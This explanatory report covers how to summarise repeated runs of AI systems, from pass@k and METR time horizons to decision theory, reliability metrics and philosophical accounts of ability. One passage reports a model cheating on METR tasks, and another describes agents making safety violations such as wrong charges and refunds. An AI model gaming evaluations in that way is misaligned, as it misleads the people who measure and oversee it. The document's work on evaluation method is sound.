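Dragoi and colleagues question the value of the base models' lead at large k. On a version of their probability questions that differed from the training problems, the base model clearly beat the trained ones when it had many attempts. But this lead came from problems that it solved less than 1 per cent of the time, and its coverage dropped sharply when they counted only problems with a success probability of at least 0.025. Averaged over five kinds of problem, the base model reached a success probability of 0.8 on 1.1 per cent of problems, compared with 12.0 per cent for a version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

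### Agents that act over many steps

Yue and colleagues suggested that training might add more when a model interacts with an environment over several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of texts. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The researchers gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

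The base model solved 77 questions at least once, and the trained model solved 81. On single attempts the trained model did slightly worse, at 33.5 per cent against the base model's 36.3, so it took the lead only as k grew. This is the reverse of the earlier pattern. A third model, which had learned from worked examples of the same training questions, solved only 73 at least once.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but their evidence is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On 100 maths problems unrelated to the training, the trained model gained three and lost three. The base model failed all 64 attempts at each of the five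 questions, but this rules out only success probabilities above about 4.6 per cent, so it may have been able to solve them too.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, with two base models, several training algorithms and up to 128 attempts per task. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but their lead depended on how many turns each attempt allowed, where a turn is one action by the agent and one reply from the environment. The table gives pass@8 for the larger model, before and after training with GRPO.

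| Task | Base, a quarter of the turns | Trained, a quarter of the turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with holes | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Writing and revising programs | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Using software tools | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Querying databases | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The trained model beats its base model on every task when given all the turns, but does worse on every task when given only a quarter of them. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues gave both models the same half-finished attempts and compared their next actions. The trained model chose better in only 42.8 per cent of positions on the grid and 46.8 per cent in programming. But it was much better at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted an error, it finished 38.5 per cent of the programming tasks, against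 22.9 per cent for the base model.

Recovery takes extra turns, so a tight turn limit removes most of its benefit. A model trained with varying turn limits beat the base model on all four tasks, even with a quarter of the turns. A turn limit is part of the task, like a memory limit, so a system's best performance depends on the limit the tester sets.

### How rare a success can be

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, define an ability by two thresholds. They made 128 attempts at each problem. If none succeeded, the success probability is probably below 0.023, and they class the problem as out of reach. They class it as feasible if the success probability is at least 0.125, an average of one success in eight attempts. Problems between the thresholds count as neither, so a single lucky answer is not enough to show an ability.

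The experiment used four invented systems of algebra, which the models could not have memorised. In one of them, the elements are sequences of knitting instructions in which neighbouring opposites cancel. The researchers trained models from three families on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. Of the previously infeasible problems, 22.6 per cent became feasible, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent. Some models also got worse at single operations they had previously done well.

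Wang and colleagues explain the gains by the way step probabilities multiply. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.3, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Raising the probability for each step to 0.7 gives 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent. In their results, the correlation between the product of the step probabilities and success on whole problems ranged from 0.69 to 0.96.

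In the same example, the two sides of the dispute would describe the model differently, and both descriptions would fit the roughly seventyfold rise in its success rate. At the starting rate of 0.24 per cent, the model would probably fail all 128 attempts, and Wang and colleagues would say that training gave it a new ability. With 1,024 attempts, it would succeed at least once 92 per cent of the time, and Yue and colleagues, who consider that number of attempts realistic, would say that it had the ability all along.

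## Choosing a summary by how the system will be used

### When no choice is needed

A buyer can sometimes rank two systems without settling on a summary. Suppose a revised version of system A scores 55 with probability 0.1, 60 with probability 0.5 and 65 with probability 0.4. It reaches 60 in 90 per cent of runs, against 75 per cent for the original, and 65 in 40 per cent, against 25. The original isn't more likely to reach any score. Statisticians call this relation *first-order stochastic dominance*. System X dominates system Y if

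P(X ≥ t) ≥ P(Y ≥ t) for every score t

and the inequality is strict for at least one t.

If system X dominates system Y, X never ranks lower on the mean, the median, the minimum or any other quantile. When their runs are paired by rank, from worst to best, X scores at least as much as Y in every pair. Any summary that cannot fall when scores rise therefore ranks X at least as high as Y. The two versions of A, for example, tie on the median (60) and the minimum (55), but their means are 60 and 61.5. A dominant system can still lose on a single run, and if each version of A makes one independent run, the original scores higher in 20 per cent of cases.

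On a single pass/fail task, one of two systems always dominates unless they are tied, because the success probability determines the whole distribution. For scores on a scale, a tester can check with a *performance profile*, a curve that plots the chance of reaching each score. These are some points on the profiles of the three systems from the earlier table:

| Score to reach | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
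| 50 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 55 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 65 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Every pair of curves crosses, so no system dominates another. The curves for B and C cross twice, with C's higher up to 50, B's higher between 50 and 100, and C's higher again above 100. When scores can't be negative, the mean is the area under the curve, which for C is 50 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 75.

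Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks. On 55 Atari games, the algorithm IQN looked better than Rainbow at scores of twice the human level and above, and worse at lower scores. Their profiles pool runs from all games, so a crossing may mean the algorithms are good at different games. It may also be noise, so they draw a confidence band around each curve.

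### Reaching a required score

Each row of the table gives the systems' chances of reaching the score a user needs. For a score of 60, the chances are 0.75 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.1 for C. For 70, they are 0, 0.7 and 0.1, so A falls from first place to last. Only C has any chance of reaching 300. Chollet's threshold, by contrast, applies to the average over runs.

The user can also fix a probability and find the score that each system reaches that often. At 50 per cent, this score is the median. At 80 per cent, it is 55 for A, 50 for C and 0 for B.

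### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fixes the probability in the same way but measures the difficulty of tasks instead of scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by the time a human expert needs for it. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent makes six runs on each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

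success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half, so h is the *50% time horizon*. Setting it to 0.8 instead gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/b).

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these figures from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95 per cent intervals in the last two columns:

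| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Interval for the 50% horizon | Interval for the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 | about 190 | 8.5 to 55.1 | about 100 to 400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 70 | 5.3 to 60.6 | 27 to 170 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 90 | 3.9 to 11.6 | 52 to 159 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 66 | 3.3 to 13.6 | 32 to 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 54 | 3.1 to 12.8 | 24 to 109 |
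| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 49 | 2.7 to 10.4 | 21 to 105 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Claude's two horizons imply a b of about 0.59, and Gemini's imply 0.96. With these values, the curves cross at tasks of about 2.3 hours, where both models succeed 73% of the time. Gemini would be the better choice for tasks shorter than that and Claude for longer ones, but the intervals overlap far too much to establish this.

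Extending the same two curves to 99% success gives horizons of about 19 seconds for Claude and three minutes for Gemini. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks or a small change of method could shift the result a lot.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have a success rate far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with one recurring task of that length would learn more from trying the model on it a few times than from the horizon.

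The newest systems are the hardest to measure. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take people. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

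The human times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so the trend is much more robust than any one model's horizon. Equal ratios of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

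A buyer also needs the system to be reliable enough on the buyer's own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI published on its internal research tasks. For September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is inferred from scores on other benchmarks, not measured by METR, and the ratio drops to 33 when Naam matches the models. A gap in this direction is still unsurprising, because METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier tasks.

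### Converting scores into values

Decision theorists have a general answer to the question of which summary to use. The user first converts each possible score into a number for what it is worth, called its *utility*, and then takes the mean of those numbers. Here are three users of systems A, B and C:

| What a score is worth | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| The score, but nothing extra above 100 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
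| The score, minus 100 if it is below 55 | 60 | 40 | −15 |

Each system comes out best once, even though every entry is a mean. The chance of reaching a required score is also a mean, taken over values that are 1 for runs that meet the requirement and 0 for runs that fall below it. Pass^k, the chance that all of k runs succeed, is a mean too if the user values a batch of k runs at 1 when every run succeeds and at 0 otherwise.

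John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the argument for this in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, with a proof in the second edition of 1947. In its modern form it puts four conditions on a user's preferences between gambles:

1. The user can compare any two gambles.
2. The preferences don't run in circles.
3. If X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
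4. If X is better than Y, then a coin toss between X and Z is better than a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles by the mean of some utility. The third condition also provides a way to measure that utility. Suppose the worst score has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. If the user would be equally happy with a guaranteed score of 60 or with a 40 per cent chance of the best score and otherwise the worst, then 60 has a utility of 0.4. Unlike the earlier argument for the plain average score, this one doesn't rely on the law of large numbers, so it also applies to a buyer who will run the system only once.

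### Objections and rivals

Few users know their exact utilities, and the thousands of users of a public leaderboard have different ones, but partial knowledge is often enough to choose a system. If X has first-order dominance over Y, X is the better choice for everyone who prefers more points to fewer. If each extra point is also worth no more than the one before, a weaker condition is enough. X has *second-order stochastic dominance* over Y when, for every target score, X's average shortfall below the target is no larger than Y's. A system that always scores 70 meets this condition against B, which has the same mean, so no user of this kind would prefer B. Where neither condition holds, the user can try several plausible sets of utilities and see whether the winner changes.

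Another objection concerns risk. In 1953 Maurice Allais posed two choices, given here in round figures. The first is between a certain million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of a million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of a million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many people choose the certain million in the first and the gamble on five million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, their first choice implies that 0.11 times the utility of a million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of five million, and their second implies the opposite, so no set of utilities fits both choices.

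Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), admitted that he had made the same choices. He then wrote the gambles out as lotteries with 100 tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same under either option, and the other 11 offer the same payoffs in both choices. Savage concluded that he had made a mistake and changed his second answer.

Lara Buchak (2013), in *Risk and Rationality*, defends the people who don't change theirs. Her rule sorts the possible utilities from worst (u₁) to best, writes Pᵢ for the chance of getting at least uᵢ, and lets the user choose a function r that adjusts these chances:

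risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

With r(P) = P, this is the ordinary mean. A cautious user might choose r(P) = P², which lowers the performance profile before the area under it is measured. If the scores serve as utilities, A then gets 58.1, C 52.5 and B 49, which are exactly their expected minimums over two runs. More generally, r(P) = P^k gives the expected minimum of k runs. Buchak's theory therefore allows this summary, even though it is not the mean of any utility of a single score.

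The rule violates the fourth condition, and critics object that its followers can make a plan and then want to abandon it halfway through, although nothing unexpected has happened. The ranking also depends on whether the user applies the rule to each use or to the total. Applied to the total of a hundred independent uses, r(P) = P² puts C first with about 7,100 points, ahead of B with 6,700 and A with 6,000, because a hundred uses even out most of the risk. A cautious user who judges each of many uses separately therefore gives up points for protection that the number of uses already provides.

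*Quantile maximisers* choose the option with the highest median, or the highest score at some other fixed percentile. Charles Manski studied this rule in 1988, and Marzena Rostek worked out the conditions on preferences that lead to it in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010). Users need only rank the outcomes, without saying how much better one is than another, so the rule suits results such as "unusable", "needs editing" and "ready to publish". But it takes no account of scores away from the chosen percentile, so someone who goes by the median sees no difference between the two versions of A, although one dominates the other.

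The most cautious rule is *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It chooses the option with the best worst case. John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) imagines someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight that might crash, so someone following maximin would take the New York job, however safe the flight is. Harsanyi was answering the philosopher John Rawls, who had not recommended the rule for ordinary choices. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) limited it to situations in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face outcomes they could hardly accept.

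Repeated runs usually remove the first of these features by providing estimates of the probabilities, but they can't do this for failures too rare to have appeared in the test. An operator who could not survive such a failure is in a situation close to the one Rawls had in mind, and has a reason to limit what the system can do, whatever its average score.

### What each use calls for

The even benchmark, where every task has a success probability of 0.5, and the split one, where half the tasks have 0.9 and half 0.1, make the differences between uses concrete:

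| Use | Even | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent uses: share that succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Five tasks drawn at random, all must succeed | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| One random task done five times, all must succeed | 3.1% | 29.5% |
| Up to five tries at one random task, with a perfect check | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Average number of tries until the first success | 2 | 5.6 |

A user with many independent uses should go by the mean, under the premises discussed earlier. For a single use with a pass mark, only the chance of reaching the mark counts. In a contest, the score to beat is a rival's. If A, B and C each make one run and the highest score wins a prize, B wins 63 per cent of the time, A wins 27 per cent and C wins 10 per cent, although C has the highest mean. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a similar quantity for training algorithms, the chance that one beats another on a random task.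 For one published improvement, the newer algorithm had only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating the older one.

Pass^k measures the chance of succeeding at the same task k times in a row, so it does not always suit a chain of different steps that must all succeed. If each step is a fresh random draw from the benchmark, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the average success rate to the kth power, which is the same for the even and split benchmarks. If the chain consists of particular tasks, the chance is the product of their separate success probabilities. A two-step job with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 succeeds 9 per cent of the time, whereas squaring their average gives 25 per cent. Long chains need very reliable steps. Twenty independent steps with success rates of 95 per cent all succeed only 36 per cent of the time, and raising that to 90 per cent requires a success rate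 of 99.5 per cent per step.

When users can retry and reliably check each result, the right summary depends on when they stop. If they stop after at most k tries, it is pass@k, the chance of at least one success. A user who keeps trying until something works needs 1/p tries on average, where p is the task's success probability. If a success is worth eight times the cost of a try, this user gains on average 6.9 times that cost on a task with p = 0.9 and loses twice that cost on a task with p = 0.1. The average of 1/p over the tasks therefore matters more to this user than the average of p.

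An unreliable check makes the single-run success rate important again. Let the check accept every correct answer but also 5 per cent of wrong ones, and let the user take the first answer it accepts. That answer is correct with probability

p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

which is 99.4 per cent when p is 0.9 but 69 per cent when p is 0.1. More retries don't help, because each one also gives a wrong answer another chance to get through.

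When a single failure would end all further use, the choice of system depends on how many uses are planned. For example, one system might earn 100 points per successful use and fail ruinously in 1 per cent of uses, while another earns 60 points and fails in 0.1 per cent. If the only harm from failure is the loss of later uses, the expected totals over 20 uses are about 1,800 and 1,190 points. The second system overtakes the first after a little more than 120 uses, and with no limit on the number of uses it earns about 60,000 points before failing, against 9,900 for the first. If failure also does other harm, the second system moves ahead sooner. The user needs an upper limit on the failure rate rather than a best estimate, because the best estimate would be zero after a test with no failures.

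### Keeping consistency and safety apart

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) replaced the single success rate with twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA, with 165 tasks for a general assistant, and the airline part of *τ-bench*. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

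Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. It is 1 for a task that always succeeds, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and also 1 for one that always fails. This separates consistency from accuracy, so the measure means little without a success rate beside it. With the true probabilities in place of p̂, the even benchmark scores 0 and the split one 0.64.

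Estimating consistency from five runs makes systems look more consistent than they are. A task with a success probability of one half has an average measured consistency of 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly and often split four to one. The bias is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

All the models had low to modest consistency, even those that solved many tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. Most models coped well with simulated faults, such as tools that timed out, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Overall reliability rose only a little over the 24 months, moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks with one harness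 each are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues explain that safety violations belong to the tail of the distribution, and that an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent. If such an agent scored 0.80 on each of the other three measures and 0.99 on safety, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85 despite the catastrophic harm.

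The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent with grave violations in 1 per cent of tasks and one with minor violations in 4 per cent therefore both score 0.99. An operator who fears grave violations is better served by their frequency alone, and the researchers break the *τ-bench* violations down by severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations.

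They also recommend stricter reliability requirements for systems that act more autonomously. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a programmer who reviews its work, but unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

### Fixing the summary in advance

A, B and C each come first on some reasonable summary, so a developer who picks the summary after seeing the results can truthfully report first place for any of them. Picking the summary afterwards can also make a chance difference look real. If a tester makes five independent comparisons of two equally good systems, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. Summaries of the same runs are not independent, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5 per cent.

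Agarwal and colleagues found that a training algorithm called CURL had been wrongly ranked above an older one, DER, because the two were scored by different procedures. The usual score is an algorithm's performance at the end of training, but CURL's published results came from a procedure that involves taking a maximum. When the researchers scored DER by CURL's procedure, its results were far above CURL's published ones. Taking a maximum gives a large advantage even when nothing improves. If ten versions of a program are equally good and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of the ten scores is on average 7.7 points above their true level.

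Before the first run, a tester should therefore write down the intended use, the summary, any pass mark or value of k, the number of runs, and how crashes and cheating will be treated. The treatment of crashes and cheating can matter more than the choice between mean and median. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. According to Metavert, its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. If a problem like this appears only during the test, the tester can still change the rule, as long as the report also gives the result under the original rule.

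## Whether a success rate is an ability

Researchers who disagree about whether training gives a model new abilities have to ask whether a summary of repeated runs measures an ability, though a buyer who cares only about results does not. Philosophers have asked a similar question about people for decades, and some now define an ability as something very close to a success rate.

### The missed putt

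The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined missing a very short putt that he was able to hole. He meant that he was able to hole it under "conditions as they precisely were," not that he usually holes such putts or would have holed this one in better weather.

Austin aimed his example at the traditional conditional analysis, which holds that a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abilities*, 2010). Austin tried and missed, so by this analysis he lacked the ability. Some philosophers accept that result and say he had only a general ability to hole putts of this kind.

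Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, replaces the conditional with a proportion. On this "success view", an agent has an ability if and only if the agent succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which the agent intends to act. The proportion is the *modal success rate*:

modal success rate = relevant situations with the intention and success / relevant situations with the intention

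Jaster distinguishes the modal success rate from the agent's track record, which is the share of actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is evidence for the modal success rate, much as the average of ten runs is evidence for the expected score. On this view, Austin's miss is one failure among many possible successes, so he still has the ability.

The success view also separates agents whom the conditional analysis can't. In Jaster's example, one weather forecaster is right 99 per cent of the time and another is right 55 per cent of the time. On a day when both would be right, the conditional analysis rates them as equally able.

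The context determines which situations are relevant and how high a proportion of successes is sufficient. A gymnast with a broken arm can do a handstand if the relevant situations include ones where the arm is healthy, but not if it is broken in all of them. But Austin's "precisely" can't mean that everything stays fixed, because he would miss every time if every situation included the same twitch of his hand. As with Mr Brown's answers, the rate can be between 0 and 1 only if something varies.

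For scores on a scale, Jaster combines how often an agent succeeds with how well, but doesn't commit to using the average score. We may compare pianists by their best performances, emergency doctors by their worst and fund managers by their average. For a pass/fail task, this view supports using the success probability with a threshold, as in Chollet's definition of solving a task.

### When the attempt itself fails

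A success rate among attempts leaves out the occasions when no attempt is made. Storrs‑Fox (2023) bases an objection on this in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, using the example of Emma, who can take a red sugar ball only by trying to. She succeeds whenever she tries, but small errors in her brain sometimes distract her before she forms the intention. Her success rate among attempts is 100 per cent, yet her ability isn't perfect, because she sometimes fails to take a ball through no choice of her own.

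Jaster can deal with someone who never forms the intention. A coma patient doesn't intend to raise an arm in any relevant situation, so there are no attempts that could succeed, and the patient lacks the ability. Emma's case is harder because she tries in some relevant situations and succeeds in all of those.

Jaster accepts that the ability to form an intention can be unreliable too, but thinks this needs a separate account. She tentatively suggests measuring it by how often agents form an intention when they have overriding reason to. Storrs‑Fox considers adding this measure to the success view but finds two problems. People sometimes fail to intend what they have every reason to do, such as eating their spinach, simply because they don't want to. And someone who forms an intention easily in ordinary life might fail to do so when the stakes are high, so a measure based on high-stakes situations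 would understate their ordinary ability.

Storrs‑Fox instead starts from individual successes, defining the *fragility* of a success as the proportion of close situations in which the agent fails, excluding those in which the agent deliberately doesn't act. Emma's failures through distraction count against her, but a golfer's deliberate miss to cheer up a friend is excluded. An ability is as unreliable as its least fragile success. Learning a trick shot that rarely works therefore doesn't make Austin worse at holing putts, since he can still use the ordinary shot.

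This account favours the success rate of the best available method over the result of the best run, because a single success, such as a lucky trick shot, could easily have been a failure. For an AI system, the methods might be different prompts or temperatures. DeepSWE-preview did much worse at temperature 0 than at a higher temperature, so its score at the higher temperature would be the better guide to what it can do.

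The account needs limits on what counts as a method. Storrs‑Fox says that hitting a bullseye from two inches away doesn't normally count, and a prompt that contains the answer shouldn't either. He leaves open a harder case, in which a safe's code is 83463. Someone who doesn't know the code can easily enter those digits, but in one sense can't open the safe. A model that would succeed with a prompt nobody has found is in a similar position.

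Testers face Emma's problem whenever a run ends without a real attempt. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds 81 times, fails nine times and never starts the task in the other ten. Its success rate is 90 per cent among attempts and 81 per cent overall. If four of the ten were deliberate refusals and six were lapses, Storrs‑Fox's rule excludes only the refusals, which gives 81 out of 96, or about 84 per cent. A customer who needs the work done should use 81 per cent, whatever the reason for the missing attempts.

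A defender of the success view can avoid the problem for machines by counting every run in which the system receives the task, not only those in which it tries. Jaster allows triggers other than intentions for abilities such as digestion, so this isn't a large change to the view. However, it makes a deliberate refusal look like an inability.

### Small risks and good odds

Kikkert (2022) argues in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* that a high success rate isn't enough for someone to *exercise* an ability. Her first argument concerns a translator. Suppose that getting a sentence right counts as exercising an ability as long as the risk of error was small. If that risk is 1 per cent per sentence, the translator exercises an ability with every sentence she gets right. But if errors are independent, her chance of getting a whole 200-sentence text right is only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per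 cent. A perfect translation would then be mostly luck, even though she exercised an ability with every sentence.

Kikkert therefore requires success in *all* of the very nearest situations, those that differ only slightly from the actual one. Under this requirement, if no sentence in a text could easily have gone wrong, the text as a whole could not easily have gone wrong either.

Her second argument is about control. Anyone can roll below six with a fair die five times out of six. A golfer who holes five putts out of six has the same success rate, but has control over the result that the person rolling the die lacks.

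Defenders of success rates can answer both arguments. They can treat translating the text as an ability of its own, with a success rate of 13 per cent, and deny that separate abilities must combine into a larger one. For the die, they can reply that the intention makes no difference, because a player who wants a six still rolls one only one time in six. On this reply, an ability requires a success rate above chance. Testers compare scores on multiple-choice questions with the score from guessing for the same reason.

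Kikkert's condition is hard to apply to language models. If runs that differ only in their random draws count as very near, a model that succeeds in 99.9 per cent of runs never exercises an ability. She could reply that the nearest situations are only those at least as normal as the actual one, and that a very improbable draw isn't normal. But if the tester ignores every risk below one in a thousand, a text of 1,000 sentences, each with a risk just under that limit, still goes wrong about 63 per cent of the time, and the translator's problem returns. To avoid this, she would have to define nearness by something other than probability, and it is unclear what that would be for random draws.

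Her account separates control from *global availability*, the range of circumstances in which an agent has the option of succeeding. A learner driver may have full control when parking on one quiet street but no chance of parking anywhere else. For AI systems, the closest measure of control is the share of tasks a system passes on every run, and the closest measure of global availability is the share it passes at least once. On *Thinkingbox*, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than Kimi-K3 on the first measure but lower on the second.

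A hypothetical agent shows how the three accounts differ. It fails to start in 10 per cent of runs. When it starts, it uses one of two methods, each half the time. One succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent.

| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes among all runs | 49.5% |
| Successes among attempts (Jaster) | 55% |
| Successes with the better method, including failures to start (Storrs‑Fox) | 81% |
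| Success in all the nearest situations (Kikkert) | Not determined by these rates |

The last row has no number because the rates don't show how close the failures are to the successes.

### What counts as trying for a program

Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin brought the conditional analysis to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Because success need only be reliable, one failure, such as Austin's missed putt, doesn't refute a claim of ability.

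"Tried" is harder to apply, because a tester can't look up a model's intentions. A model that answers a chess question badly may be unable to play chess, or it may be imitating the weak players in its training data. Prompts, worked examples and extra training can make the second explanation less likely. But extra training also changes the model, so a success afterwards may show what it can learn rather than what it could already do.

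A success rate also depends on the circumstances of the test. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, describes four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards. Marvin can do it only while listening to one particular song, Mary with any heavy metal, Marty with any classical music and Margot with any music at all. None of them can do it in silence, so a silent test would give all four a score of 0, while a test with Marvin's song would give him a perfect score. Kittle concludes that an ability always relates to a set of circumstances, even when nobody mentions them. Likewise, if an agent works with only one harness, its ability is relative to that harness.

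### Different theories, the same answers

Jo and Wilson object that most AI testers never say what they mean by a capability. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026), they argue that testers who use an average score are assuming classical test theory, in which each answer is a true score plus random error. Other theories lead to different conclusions from the same answers.

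In a *skill-mastery model*, a system either has or lacks each of several skills. For example, the question 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. If a system has every skill a question requires, it answers correctly unless it slips. Otherwise, it can only guess. Suppose the chance of a slip is 10 per cent and the chance of a lucky guess is 20 per cent. On a quiz where half the questions require only addition and half require both skills, a system that can add but not subtract averages (0.9 + 0.2)/2, or 55 per cent. Under the model, this score reflects mastery of addition and a complete lack of subtraction, rather than a middling ability in arithmetic.

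The result depends on which skills the tester assigns to each question. Jo and Wilson analysed the same test results using two different assignments. Under the first, poor film recommendations counted as evidence of weak social reasoning. The second added a skill for knowledge of the world, which accounted for much of the poor performance, and the models' social reasoning scores rose markedly.

### Equal averages, unequal abilities

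*Item response theory*, which many standardised school tests use, treats ability as an unobserved quantity θ that determines the chance of a right answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(aθ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the question, and a, its *discrimination*, describes how strongly the chance of success depends on ability. METR's time horizon uses a curve of the same form, with difficulty measured by the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task.

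Suppose two questions have a discrimination of 2, two have a discrimination of 0.5, and b is 0 for all four. System X answers only the first two correctly, and system Y only the last two, so both average 50 per cent. The estimate of θ is the value that makes the observed answers most probable. At that value, the discriminations of the correctly answered questions add up to

the sum, over all questions, of a × P(correct)

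For X, the left-hand total is 2 + 2 = 4, which gives θ = 0.86. For Y, it is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives θ = −0.86. On another question like the first two, X's predicted success rate is 85 per cent and Y's is 15 per cent. Four answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same for a long test.

Differences in difficulty alone would not give X and Y different values of θ. If all the questions had the same discrimination, any two right answers out of four would give the same θ, even if one system had solved the two hardest questions and the other the two easiest. Difficulty matters when systems take different tests. With a discrimination of 1, a system that gets half the questions right has an ability of 1 if they all have b = 1, but −1 if they are easier questions with b = −1.

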